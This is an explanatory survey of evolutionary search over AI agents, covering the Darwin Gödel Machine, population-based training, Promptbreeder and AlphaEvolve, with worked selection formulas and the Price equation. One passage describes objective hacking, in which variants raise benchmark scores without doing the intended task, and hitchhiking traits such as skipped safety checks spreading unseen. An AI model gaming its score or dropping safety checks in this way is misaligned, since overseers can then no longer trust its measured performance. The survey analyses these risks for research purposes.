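# Evolutionary search over AI agents: heredity, variation and unintended traits in systems that copy, mutate and select

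## Copying, varying and selecting software agents: the basic loop

Evolutionary search improves a design by copying it, changing the copies, testing them and making more copies of the ones that do well. Researchers now apply it to AI agents, which are programs in which a language model works through a task by running a command, reading the result and choosing the next command. The population may be made up of prompts, ordinary programs, the code of whole agents, or neural networks together with their training settings. Each member of the population is called a variant.

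*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a foundation model, which is a large network trained on broad data, inside a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Either part can improve. Further training changes the model's numerical weights, which is slow but can consolidate gains across many tasks. Editing the scaffold is usually faster and easier to undo. Most evolutionary searches over agents edit only the scaffold and leave the base model frozen, meaning its weights stay fixed for the whole run. Parent and offspring therefore share the same model, with its knowledge and tendencies, and differ only in the code and text around it.

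### The loop in five steps

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started such a search from one coding agent, a program that tries to repair a described fault in a software repository. The agent had two tools. One ran shell commands. The other, an editor, could display, create or overwrite a file, but could not change part of one. To correct a single line with the editor, the agent had to rewrite the entire file, which risked damaging unrelated code. A search can remove this handicap as follows.

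1. Choose a parent. The search draws a variant from the archive, the stored collection of variants. At the start the archive holds only the original agent.
2. Fork it. The search copies the parent's code, so that the copy can change while the original stays as it was.
3. Change the copy. Whatever makes the change is the variation operator. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a language model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, such as an editor that can alter part of a file. The parent then carries out the proposal as a programming job on its own code.
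4. Score the copy. An evaluator, which is a program or benchmark that gives each variant a number, runs the new agent on a set of tasks. Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench, a collection of real faults from public Python projects, and the score is the percentage that the agent repairs.
5. Keep or discard. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps every copy that runs and can still edit code, including copies that score below their parents. Other systems apply stricter rules.

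The loop then repeats. Over 80 rounds on SWE-bench, the best score rose from 20% to 50%. Of the new agents, 51.3% could still edit code and so entered the archive.

Two variants from this run, numbers 6 and 24, received a better file editor. Variant 6 kept the overwrite command and gained modes for changing numbered lines or replacing a given piece of text. It also gained a check that blocked these edits if they changed the beginning or end of the file too much. Variant 24 replaced the overwrite command with one that swaps one passage for another, provided that the old passage occurs exactly once in the file. Variant 6 scored 23.3% and variant 24 scored 40.5%. Zhang and colleagues present the pair as an example of two implementations of the same goal that differ greatly in quality.

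However, the new editing command may not account for the whole 17-point gap. The published code changes show that variant 24 descended from an agent whose editor could already display a chosen range of lines, whereas variant 6 started from the original editor. The percentages are also consistent with scores of 14 out of 60 tasks and 81 out of 200, which would mean the two variants were scored on tests of different lengths. Only the strongest agents went on to the longer test.

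### Lewontin's conditions, applied to software

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour; the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates; and fitness is heritable, meaning that a parent's contribution to future generations correlates with that of its offspring. While all three hold, the population will evolve.

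Lewontin's principles require neither a particular mechanism of inheritance nor organisms. Genes satisfy them, and Lewontin noted that cultural inheritance would too. One of his examples is a set of test-tube experiments in which an enzyme copied strands of RNA. In the presence of a chemical that hinders copying, a mutant strand doubled in 2.0 minutes and the original in 4.1. Without the chemical, both doubled in one minute. A software variant's advantage may likewise disappear outside the benchmark used to select it.

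*Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) points out that the third principle is stricter than evolution requires. Suppose tall individuals leave more offspring than short ones and height is heritable. The next generation will be taller, even if height makes no difference to reproduction from then on. It is enough for the trait to be heritable. Lewontin's 1980 wording is closer to this. It requires the variation to be partly heritable, so that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals. The usual short list of conditions is therefore variation, differences in reproductive success, and heredity.

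For software, variation means differences in behavior. Two agents whose code differs only in comments, which the computer ignores, behave the same, so selection has no basis for favoring either. Selection can act on the difference between an editor that overwrites whole files and one that replaces individual passages.

Differences in reproductive success mean that some variants leave more retained offspring than others. Deleting the less successful variants is not enough, because the survivors must also reproduce. Godfrey-Smith considers a population in which one type dies of disease faster than another and none reproduce, and concludes that such culling is part of evolution by natural selection but does not amount to it. By that standard, a program that drafts a hundred answers and keeps only the best has selected without evolving anything.

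Heredity means that a child resembles its parent more than it resembles a variant picked at random. Forking makes the child's code resemble its parent's almost automatically, since the child begins as an exact copy, but their behaviour can still differ greatly because one faulty line can stop an agent from working. The biologist John Endler's version of the conditions, which Godfrey-Smith quotes, requires a resemblance between parent and offspring that is at least partly independent of their common environment. A frozen base model that all variants share is part of that environment. It makes the whole population alike, but by itself it explains none of the differences between variants, and heritability is the share of those differences that parents pass on to their offspring.

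Godfrey-Smith holds that evolution can run on directed variation as well as blind mutation, and that biology draws no important theoretical line between natural and artificial selection. A process can therefore still be evolutionary when a language model proposes changes meant as improvements and people set the goal. But selection may explain less of the outcome when variation is directed. This matters a great deal for software agents, because when a new variant scores well, much of the credit may belong to the model that wrote the change and little to the choice of parent.

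### Score and reproductive success

Biologists and computer scientists use "fitness" to mean different things, as Eiben and Smith explain in *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things*. In nature, fitness is an effect of selection and reproduction, which an observer measures afterwards. In an evolutionary algorithm, the designer defines fitness beforehand, and it drives selection and reproduction. "Score" is a clearer name for the designer's number. "Reproductive success" then means the number of retained offspring that a variant leaves.

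In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a variant's chance of becoming a parent is designed to rise with its score and fall with the number of working children it already has. A variant with three working children is a quarter as likely to be chosen as one with the same score and no working children. This spreads the search over more lineages (chains of parents from a variant back to the first). A variant with a perfect score would have no further children, because the system chooses parents only from variants with imperfect scores.

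Variants also differ in how much time they have to reproduce. An archive keeps old variants available, so one that appears in round 5 of 80 has about 75 more rounds in which to become a parent, while one that appears in round 78 has two. The usual lists of conditions for evolution assume that whole generations replace one another in step. Godfrey-Smith notes that this is literally true of annual plants and many insects, but not of most organisms. It is not true of archives either, so a count of offspring alone will favour older variants.

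An agent that rewrites its own code will have more of its modified copies retained if its edits rarely break them. Zhang and colleagues assume that agents with higher benchmark scores are better at modifying themselves, because both tasks involve programming, but the benchmark measures that ability only indirectly. A trait that made copies less likely to break could spread without raising the score of any agent that carried it.

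### Ancestry

Eiben and Smith trace the idea of solving problems by simulated evolution to a report that Alan Turing wrote in 1948. Several schools developed it separately from the 1960s on and merged in the 1990s. One of them, genetic programming, evolves programs. It commonly stores a program as a tree, mutates it by replacing a branch with a randomly generated one, and recombines two parents by exchanging branches. Eiben and Smith consider the randomness a strength because it carries none of the designer's preconceptions. Their example is an antenna flown on NASA's ST5 spacecraft, which came from a search through thousands of designs, many with shapes that an expert would have been unlikely to draw. In program code, randomness is also a drawback, because a random change to a working program usually breaks it.

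A separate line of work concerned programs that modify themselves. In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat's EURISKO stored its own problem-solving rules as objects that it could edit and test. The program had no reliable evaluator of its own, and according to Ren and colleagues, its success depended heavily on a human user who interpreted the output and pruned unproductive rules by hand.

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed the strictest possible evaluator, a mathematical proof. The Gödel machine is a theoretical design for a program that starts with an ordinary problem-solving method and a routine that searches for proofs. It also holds axioms describing its hardware, its initial code, the available knowledge of its environment, and a utility function that assigns a number to future success. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite of the machine's code together with a proof that making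 the rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving the code as it is. When it finds both, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher. Because leaving the code alone includes the option of finding a better rewrite later, the proof must show that rewriting now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber derives from this that any rewrite the machine accepts is globally optimal relative to its axioms and resources.

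Schmidhuber states that the guarantee requires the machine to ignore every improvement it cannot prove, whether because its axioms are too weak or because it lacks the time and memory. For an agent built on a language model, this excludes nearly every improvement of interest. Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody can prove a new testing tool will help, because that depends on how the model was trained and on the tasks it is given. Their system keeps the name and the self-rewriting but replaces the proof with a benchmark. A benchmark score covers a sample of tasks rather than the machine's whole future, as a proof would, and a variant may raise its score in ways nobody intended.

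The practice of keeping an archive of mediocre variants, because they may lead to better ones, comes from a separate line of research on novelty search and quality-diversity search. A search that always builds on its current best variant can get stuck, because the route to a much better design may lead through worse ones. Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed, rewards candidates for behaving unlike earlier ones, whatever their score. Quality-diversity search collects many different kinds of solution and tries to make each kind as good as possible.

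The last component was a language model that could write the variations. In Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, a language model wrote new versions of short programs and an evaluator scored them. The model took the place of the random branch-swapping used in genetic programming, but it had learned from a large amount of human code which changes are sensible. Systems from 2025 onward use language models in the same way to vary larger programs and agents themselves.

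### Three questions about inheritance, variation and unasked-for traits

By September 2026, researchers had shown that such loops work within limits. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), concludes that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce the next ones, but that existing studies have not established that self-improvement reliably accelerates. How much of this success resembles evolution, and what else comes with it, depends on three questions.

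Lineage records list every variant with its parent and its score. They are the most direct evidence of how far offspring inherit their parents' strengths, and evolutionary theory provides ways to measure heredity from them. The records can mislead, because a parent that scored well on 60 tasks partly by luck will tend to have children that score worse, even if they inherited all of its real ability. Controlled experiments avoid this problem by rerunning the search with one part, such as the archive, removed, but they are expensive. A single run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000, which discourages repetition.

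The published designs set limits on the variation that the loops can produce. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, an agent can rewrite its own tools and workflow, but not the rule that chooses parents. Search traces record the changes that the variation operator made within those limits, ideally including the discarded ones. They therefore show whether a language model proposes a wide range of changes or keeps repeating a few ideas.

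Selection can spread traits that nobody asked for. One way is objective hacking, where a variant raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Case reports can establish that this happens, but seldom how often. Another is hitchhiking, where a trait spreads because the search copies it along with something useful. In a trivial example from the Darwin Gödel Machine's records, the rewrite that let the editor display a range of lines also deleted the line break at the end of the tool's file, and variant 24 began as a copy of an agent with that file. The missing line break is harmless, but a habit of skipping safety checks could spread the same way, and the score would not reveal it if the benchmark never tested for it. Held-out tests check for such changes by running evolved variants on tasks, or measuring properties, that were not used in selection.

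## How four systems copy, change and choose their variants

An evolutionary system's published algorithm limits what variants can inherit by specifying which parts of a parent the search copies, which parts the variation operator may change, and which variants can become parents. The algorithm is good evidence about copying but weaker evidence about heredity, which also depends on how the copies behave. The four systems described here copy network weights, prompts, programs and whole agents. In two of them, part of the mechanism that produces changes also passes from parent to child.

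### Population-based training: copying weights and settings

Training a neural network adjusts its weights automatically, but someone must choose the settings that govern the training. The learning rate, for example, determines how far the weights move at each step. Good settings are hard to find, and the best ones may change as training proceeds. Researchers used to train many networks side by side with different settings and keep the best, or train a few at a time and use each result to choose the next settings. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) combined the two approaches. Later systems have replaced the original procedure but still follow its outline.

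Each member of the population is a network with weights θ and settings h. Each training step changes θ in a way that depends on h, but never changes h. After enough steps (1 to 10 million in the computer-game experiments), the member compares its score with the scores of the others. Under one version of the rule, a member in the bottom 20% (the worst eight in a population of 40) replaces its weights and settings with those of a random member of the top 20%. It then multiplies each copied setting by either 0.8 or 1.2, at random, and resumes training.

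Mutation changes a learning rate of 0.001 to 0.0008 or 0.0012. These changes compound along a lineage, and ten reductions in a row leave about a tenth of the original value. The final network has therefore trained under a sequence of settings that built up over its lineage. When Jaderberg and colleagues trained translation networks this way, the dropout rate (the share of a network's units that training switches off at random) rose almost tenfold, fell back to its starting value and slowly climbed again. Experts had not considered schedules of that shape.

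Copying the weights means that a child inherits what its parent learned. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, and Jaderberg and colleagues compare their method to earlier Lamarckian algorithms. If a network happens to find a rewarding part of a game and learns to exploit it, its copies inherit the skill without needing the same luck. A network that scored well only by chance in its last few games has no extra skill to pass on. To avoid copying such a network, one of the selection rules compares the last ten games of two networks with a statistical test and copies the better one only if the difference is significant.

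A toy problem shows what copying adds. The true score is 1.2 − (θ₀² + θ₁²), which peaks at 1.2 when θ₀ and θ₁ are both zero, but training cannot use this formula. Two workers instead train on 1.2 − (h₀θ₀² + h₁θ₁²), one with h = (1, 0) and the other with h = (0, 1), and both start at θ = (0.9, 0.9). The first drives θ₀ to zero and never moves θ₁, and the second does the reverse, so each stops at a true score of about 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39. If the weaker worker copies the better one's θ every four steps and slightly changes its own h, progress on θ₀ can combine with progress on θ₁, and the search reaches 1.2.

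Under the copying rule, each copy has a single parent and replaces another member of the population, so the number of initial networks with surviving descendants can fall but never rise. In the two family trees that Jaderberg and colleagues drew, every final network descended from one initial network, although several large branches had survived for a long time before that.

Because weights and settings are copied together, a setting can spread merely because it accompanies good weights. A setting can also spread because it brings quick gains. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) describes population-based training as a greedy process that can lower performance later in training. Good hand-made schedules often keep the learning rate high for much of the run before reducing it. Reducing it early tends to raise the score at once, so a rule that copies whichever networks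 are currently ahead will favor early reductions. This preference for short-term improvement is an unintended result of when the networks are compared.

Population-based training has produced strong players of the video games Quake III and StarCraft II, but it is only now reaching language models. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) report that it has seen little use in post-training, the stage that teaches an already trained model to reason or act. The two systems closest to theirs are DexPBT (2023), in which, as in theirs, each learner determines when it copies a peer, and PopuLoRA (2026), which evolves teachers and students together. Xu and colleagues run eight learners at once, each trained with rewards on tasks whose answers a program can check.

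Their rules are more cautious than those of 2017. Only a learner in the bottom quarter may act, and its action depends on how far it trails the best peer:

- If the gap is small, it continues unchanged.
- If the gap is moderate, it keeps its weights and alters its own settings.
- If the gap is large, it copies the weights of a stronger learner, along with running statistics that the training procedure keeps about recent updates. It takes each setting from that learner with probability one half, keeps its own otherwise, and then alters the mixture.

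The caution is a response to noisy scores. The validation sets are small, with only 229 problems for the Enigmata puzzles, so a learner can fall behind by chance. The mixing step also weakens the link between weights and settings, since a setting now has only an even chance of spreading with the weights.

Xu and colleagues also compare learners at equal running time. Population-based training usually compares the latest state of each network. Because learners with different settings run at different speeds, the usual comparison accidentally favors those that use more computing over those that use it efficiently. The learners in the new system copy few weights relative to the whole model, because each uses low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights on top of a base model that all eight share.

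### Promptbreeder: evolving the instructions for change

*Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) froze the whole model and evolved only its prompts. The system ran on PaLM 2, a Google model from the same year, and is also outdated now, but it is still a clear example of a search that evolves part of its own variation operator.

A variant in Promptbreeder usually consists of two task-prompts and one mutation-prompt. The task-prompts are instructions for solving problems. The model receives the first one with a question and writes out some reasoning, and then receives the second one and gives the answer. The mutation-prompt is an instruction for rewriting task-prompts. If P is a task-prompt, M a mutation-prompt and the plus sign joins two texts, the new task-prompt is

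P′ = LLM(M + P).

The mutation-prompt can change in the same way, under a fixed instruction H:

M′ = LLM(H + M).

H is "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:".

To create the first population, the search gives the model a description of the problem (such as "Solve the math word problem, giving your answer as an arabic numeral"), a random mutation-prompt ("Make a variant of the prompt") and a random thinking style ("Let's think step by step"). The model's continuation becomes a task-prompt. The search keeps each mutation-prompt with the task-prompts it helped to create.

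In each generation, the search then pairs off all 50 variants and compares the scores within each pair, which come from random batches of 100 training questions. The winner stays in the population, and a mutated copy of it replaces the loser. Each generation therefore produces 25 offspring, and a run of 20 to 30 generations produces 500 to 750. The search keeps no archive of losers, so a prompt that might have led to better ones is lost after one defeat, even if it lost only because its 100 questions were harder.

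For each new copy, the search picks one of nine operators, which fall into five classes:

- *Direct mutation.* The model rewrites the parent's task-prompt as the mutation-prompt directs. Alternatively, it ignores the parent and writes a new prompt from the problem description, after the cue "A list of 100 hints:".
- *Estimation of distribution.* The model continues a list of existing prompts. The list may contain the current population, without near-duplicates, or the variant's own ancestors that were once the best in the population.
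- *Hypermutation.* The model writes a new mutation-prompt, either by improving the old one or by starting from the problem description and a thinking style. It then applies the new mutation-prompt to the task-prompt at once.
- *Lamarckian mutation.* The model reads a worked solution that led to a correct answer and guesses what instruction produced it. The guess becomes the new task-prompt.
- *Crossover and shuffling.* With a 10% chance, a task-prompt from another variant, more often a high-scoring one, replaces the one just written. Some variants also carry worked examples, which the search renews from time to time.

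One of the list operators arranges prompts from worst to best but tells the model that they run from best to worst. Fernando and colleagues had noticed that the model tended to imitate the last items in a list. When told the true order, it stayed too close to the best prompt, and the contradiction seemed to make its suggestions more diverse.

These operators differ greatly in how much a child inherits. Direct rewriting preserves at least the gist of the parent, but it can replace every word, since one of the mutation-prompts tells the model not to reuse any word of the original. The "100 hints" operator preserves nothing of the parent's task-prompt, so a child's success comes from the model and the problem description. The list operators draw on many prompts, so no single parent explains the result. You can therefore infer little about a child's ancestry from the wording of its prompt, unlike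 from the code of a forked program.

Mutation-prompts pass from winner to copy, but the search never scores them directly. A mutation-prompt survives if the task-prompts in the same variant win. It may have produced better task-prompts, or it may have been in a variant with a task-prompt that was already good. Hypermutation reduces this ambiguity a little because it tries each new mutation-prompt immediately and the next contest reflects the result, but later contests still compare whole variants.

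Everything else about Promptbreeder is fixed, including the nine operators, the instruction H and the order in which the model receives the two task-prompts. Xu and colleagues list several more recent methods, including E-SPL and WHALE, that optimize prompts or scaffolds and also train the model. In those systems, a prompt can become more or less effective because the model has changed.

### AlphaEvolve: editing programs in a shared database

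AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, evolves computer programs. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) presents the system as an extension of FunSearch, which evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines and sampled a language model millions of times. AlphaEvolve can work on files of hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples.

The user provides a working program and marks the blocks that the system may change. The starting code can be crude, for example a function that always returns the same number. All code outside the blocks is a skeleton that every descendant inherits unaltered. The user also writes the evaluator, which may return several scores. The system then repeats six steps:

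1. The database supplies a parent program and several other programs as "inspirations".
2. The system assembles a prompt from these programs, their scores, general instructions and any background that the user has added, such as equations or research papers.
3. A language model proposes changes. Each change consists of a passage to find in the parent and a passage to put in its place.
4. The system applies the changes to a copy of the parent.
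5. The evaluator runs and scores the new program.
6. If the result is promising, the program enters the database.

Novikov and colleagues illustrate the loop with a program that trains an image classifier. According to the model's reply, the current network, with three processing blocks, is too small. One change puts six lines in place of the three that define the blocks, and another switches the training method. All other lines stay the same.

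With the search-and-replace format, any text that the model does not replace passes to the child unchanged, including errors, quirks and lines that no longer do anything. For short programs, the user can let the model rewrite the entire block instead, and then each line survives only if the model repeats it. The model can also borrow ideas from the inspirations, which are programs other than the parent. A family tree that records only parents will not show these borrowings. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, which documents the commercial version, describes a database that stores each program's ancestry and links to its parents.

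Improvements can build up over a long lineage. In the search for faster ways to multiply matrices, one set of changes to the starting program took 15 mutations and altered the training method, the measure of error and the range of settings. The best-known result of that search was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best was 49, from a method Volker Strassen published in 1969.

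Testing proceeds in stages because a full evaluation can take around 100 hours of computing. A new program first runs on a small scale, which catches faulty code using little computing, and moves on to harder tests only if it does well enough on the easier ones. The user can also ask a separate language model to grade qualities that are hard to express in code, such as simplicity, and add the grade to the scores. This lets the user select for a trait that the main score ignores, but only if someone has thought of that trait.

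Scoring programs on several measures can help even when the user cares about only one. Novikov and colleagues suggest that programs that excel on different measures tend to have different structures, so including a mixture of them in the prompt leads the model to more varied ideas. The choice of which variants to keep therefore affects which new ones the model produces.

AlphaEvolve evolves programs, but the agent that writes them stays outside the population. The original system used two frozen models as the writer, Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick suggestions and Gemini 2.0 Pro for fewer, better ones. The model can also write instructions for its own future prompts, and the system evolves this part of the variation operator in a separate database. In Promptbreeder, a mutation-prompt instead belongs to one variant and is kept or discarded with it. AlphaEvolve's programs can also affect the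 writer indirectly. One of them sped up a calculation used in training Gemini by 23% on average, which shortened the model's training by 1%. This may help produce the next model, but it doesn't change the model used in the current run.

Open-source successors to AlphaEvolve include OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve, all listed in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). Another, the system in *CodeEvolve* (2025), divides its population into islands. Google offers AlphaEvolve as a service. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, Google provides the language models, the database and the component that writes prompts, while customers supply the evaluators.

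### MAP-Elites and islands

A database that always returned its best program as the parent would soon contain little besides that program and its close variants. Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve's database is "inspired by a combination" of two methods for preserving variety, MAP-Elites and island models. Versions of each method have been published, but Novikov and colleagues do not give the exact combination, so outsiders cannot calculate a program's chance of becoming a parent.

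*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes the first system. The user chooses a few features and divides the range of each into intervals, which together form a grid. Each candidate belongs in the cell that matches its features, and each cell keeps only the highest-scoring candidate found so far. For robots, the features might be height and weight, and the score might be speed. The grid would then hold the fastest tall and heavy robot found so far, the fastest tall and light robot, and so on.

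The same procedure works for programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which used AlphaEvolve to speed up calculations on encrypted data, mentions program length and code complexity as measures of diversity. If the cell for short, simple programs contains one that scores 0.62, the search discards a new short, simple program that scores 0.60. But it keeps a long, complex program that scores only 0.35 if no other program occupies its cell. That program can then become a parent, and its children may be short or simple enough to belong in a different cell.

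In the basic version, the search picks a filled cell at random and modifies the program in it. A high score protects a program from replacement but does not make it more likely than any other program in the grid to be chosen as a parent. The user's choice of features matters a lot because the grid preserves only the differences that those features capture. Two programs of similar length and complexity compete for the same cell even if they use entirely different ideas.

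An island model divides the population into groups that evolve separately. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes the island model used in FunSearch. To write a prompt, the system picks an island and draws two programs from it as parents. A higher score and shorter code both raise a program's chance of being drawn. The system sorts the two by score, labels them version 0 and version 1, and asks the model to write the next version. The model may combine the parents, extend the better one or depart from both.

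From time to time the system ranks the islands by their best programs, empties the worse half, and restarts each empty island with a copy of one of the best programs from a surviving island. Between restarts, an island does not compete with the leaders elsewhere, so it can pursue an approach that looks poor at first. But each restarted island descends from a single program and inherits all of its code, including any that did not contribute to its score. A similar effect occurs on real islands, where a few colonists determine which traits the later population carries.

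### Darwin Gödel Machine: agents that edit their own code

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each variant contains the part that implements changes. The copied repository includes the agent's main program, tools and prompts. If an agent has acquired a better file editor, it uses that editor to make its next modification, and its children inherit the editor.

In the version that Zhang and colleagues tested, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, chooses what to change, rather than the agent itself. o1 receives the parent's code, the log of a failed task, the attempted repair, and the benchmark's hidden tests with their results. It writes its proposal as a software issue, as a programmer might report a missing feature, and the parent, running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carries it out.

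Under the diagnosis prompt, proposals must help with any repository, not just the one in the failed task, and should not force the agent to use a particular tool or introduce loops that may never end. All lineages share this prompt and the same diagnosing model. If separate lineages arrive at similar general-purpose tools, the prompt and model may be the reason, as well as any advantage the tools offer. The hidden tests also create a risk that a proposal could give away the answer to a task, but Zhang and colleagues read the logs and code changes and found no sign of memorized solutions.

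Each new agent then takes tests in stages. On SWE-bench, it first attempts 10 tasks to check that it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. An agent that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts another 140, for a total of 200. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the first stage has 10 tasks and the second has 50. The agent must solve more than 40% of the first stage to reach the second.

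The archive permanently keeps every working agent that can still edit code, so about 41 of the 80 attempts on SWE-bench joined the original agent. Entry therefore selects for agents that can continue to be modified, and an agent's score matters only later, when the search chooses parents. In Promptbreeder, by contrast, a variant that loses once is removed for good.

In the code that Zhang and colleagues released, the rules of the search are in a separate program from the agent's own files. The base models are also fixed, but different roles can use different models. In the Polyglot runs, agents solved test problems with OpenAI's o3-mini but modified themselves with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The score therefore measured how well an agent's code worked with o3-mini, although the quality of its self-modifications depended on how well the code worked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

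### A worked example of parent choice

Zhang and colleagues give the parent-choice rule as a formula. If an agent has score α (a fraction between 0 and 1) and n working children, its weight is

w = sigmoid(10 × (α − 0.5)) × 1/(1 + n),

where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at x = 0. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the total weight of all eligible agents. Consider an archive with three agents:

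| Agent | Score | Working children | Sigmoid part | 1/(1 + n) | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 9 | 0.500 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.119 | 1.00 | 0.119 | 0.66 |
| C | 0.2 | 3 | 0.047 | 0.25 | 0.012 | 0.07 |

Agent A has by far the best score, but B is more than twice as likely to become the next parent. Without the adjustment for children, the probabilities would be about 0.75 for A, 0.18 for B and 0.07 for C. A would still be the most likely parent if it had three working children, but would be less likely than B if it had four.

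A difference in score matters more among low-scoring agents than among high-scoring ones. If two agents have the same number of children, one that scores 50% is about ten and a half times as likely to become a parent as one that scores 20%, although its score is only two and a half times as high. The curve flattens near the top, so an agent at 90% is only about 11% more likely to be chosen than one at 70%. Selection by score is therefore strong over the range that the SWE-bench run covered, but would weaken considerably if agents approached perfect results.

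Only working children lower a parent's weight. If every attempt to modify B produces an agent that cannot edit code, B still has no working children, so it keeps its full weight and remains the most likely parent. An agent whose copies usually survive sees its weight fall quickly. This reduces, but does not remove, the advantage of traits that merely make copies less likely to break. If the total weight of the archive stays the same, the number of retained children grows roughly with the square root of the survival rate. An agent whose copies survive twice as often would, in the long run, leave about 1.4 times as many retained children.

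Under this formula, an agent's chance of being selected depends on its own score and its number of children, but not on how good its descendants are. A parent of nine excellent agents therefore receives the same penalty as a parent of nine poor ones. A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, tries to correct this.

### The four designs side by side

Like a shared base model, nothing in the last column of this table can explain differences between variants in a single run.

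| System | What the search copies | What changes the copy | What selects | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population-based training (2017) | A network's weights and training settings | Random factors of 0.8 or 1.2 on the settings, followed by more training | Low-scoring members copy high-scoring ones over themselves | Network design, training method, evaluator, rules for copying and changing |
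| Promptbreeder (2023) | Task-prompts, a mutation-prompt and sometimes worked examples | A language model, through one of nine operators | Contests between two variants, in which a changed copy of the winner overwrites the loser | Base model, operators, the instruction for improving mutation-prompts |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | A program | Language models that propose search-and-replace edits or rewrite a whole block | Staged tests and a database inspired by MAP-Elites and islands | Language models, evaluator, code outside the marked blocks |
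| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | An agent's whole code repository | The parent agent, which carries out a separate model's proposal | Ability to edit code for entry to the archive, then score and number of working children for parenthood | Base models, diagnosis prompt, benchmark, rules for parents and archive |

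## Theory: measuring heredity and selection in an engineered population

A list of parents, children and scores can show that a population improved. Biologists have two equations for working out how much of the improvement came from choosing good parents and how much came from changes to the copies. Both equations work for any population in which every descendant has a known ancestor.

### The Price equation

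George Price, a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory, published the more general of the two in 1970:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄.

Here z is any measurable trait of a parent, such as its score or the length of its code. The parent leaves w offspring, and w̄ is the average of w over all parents, including those that leave none. Δz is the average trait value of a parent's offspring minus the parent's own value. The left side, Δz̄, is the change in the average trait value from parents to offspring.

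The first term measures selection. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is the average of w × z minus the product of the averages of w and z. It is positive when parents with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. The second term measures transmission, or how children differ from their parents, and weights each parent in proportion to its offspring. As *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) points out, a parent that reproduces little contributes little to the overall difference.

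Take three agents that score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and leave 0, 2 and 1 children:

| Parent's score (z) | Children (w) | w × z | Children's difference (Δz) | w × Δz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | +0.05 each | +0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Average: 0.333 | 1 | 0.367 | | 0 |

The selection term is 0.367 − 1 × 0.333 = +0.033, and the transmission term is 0. The children score 0.35, 0.35 and 0.40, so their average is 0.033 higher than the parents'. The selection term is positive because the worst agent left no children, even though the best agent left fewer than the middle one. The transmission term is zero only because one family's gains cancel another's loss.

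The Price equation is true by definition, so some critics consider it empty. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, replies that it is useful because it defines selection and transmission, and that predicting how a population will change next requires a model of how it works. Gardner adds that selection is often better calculated from expected numbers of offspring, which removes the effect of chance. Biologists have to estimate those numbers, whereas the designers of an evolutionary search have usually written the rule that produces them.

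In the earlier example of the Darwin Gödel Machine's rule for choosing parents, the agents scoring 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 had nine, zero and three working children, respectively. The expected score of the next parent is 0.349, only 0.015 above the archive's average. If the rule ignored existing children, the expected score would be 0.443, which is 0.110 above the average. In this archive, the adjustment for children therefore reduces selection on score to about a seventh of what it would otherwise be.

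### Which children to count

The Darwin Gödel Machine never removes agents from its archive. *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* uses a convention that counts a surviving parent as one of its own offspring. For the three agents above, this would mean comparing the original archive with an archive of six, whose average is 0.350. The improvement would shrink from 0.033 to 0.017, even though the parents and children are the same. Including the parents would dilute the improvement more in a larger archive. Comparing the parents with the new cohort alone is more informative, because the size of the archive then doesn't affect the result.

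An archive that adds agents one at a time has no natural generations, so the analyst must choose a window, such as rounds 41 to 50. According to *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018), the equation needs only an ancestor population, a descendant population, the trait values in both, and a map that assigns each descendant to one ancestor. If an agent's parent was also added during the window, the analyst can assign the agent to its ancestor that was in the archive at the start. Programs that combine ideas from several parents are harder to assign to a single ancestor.

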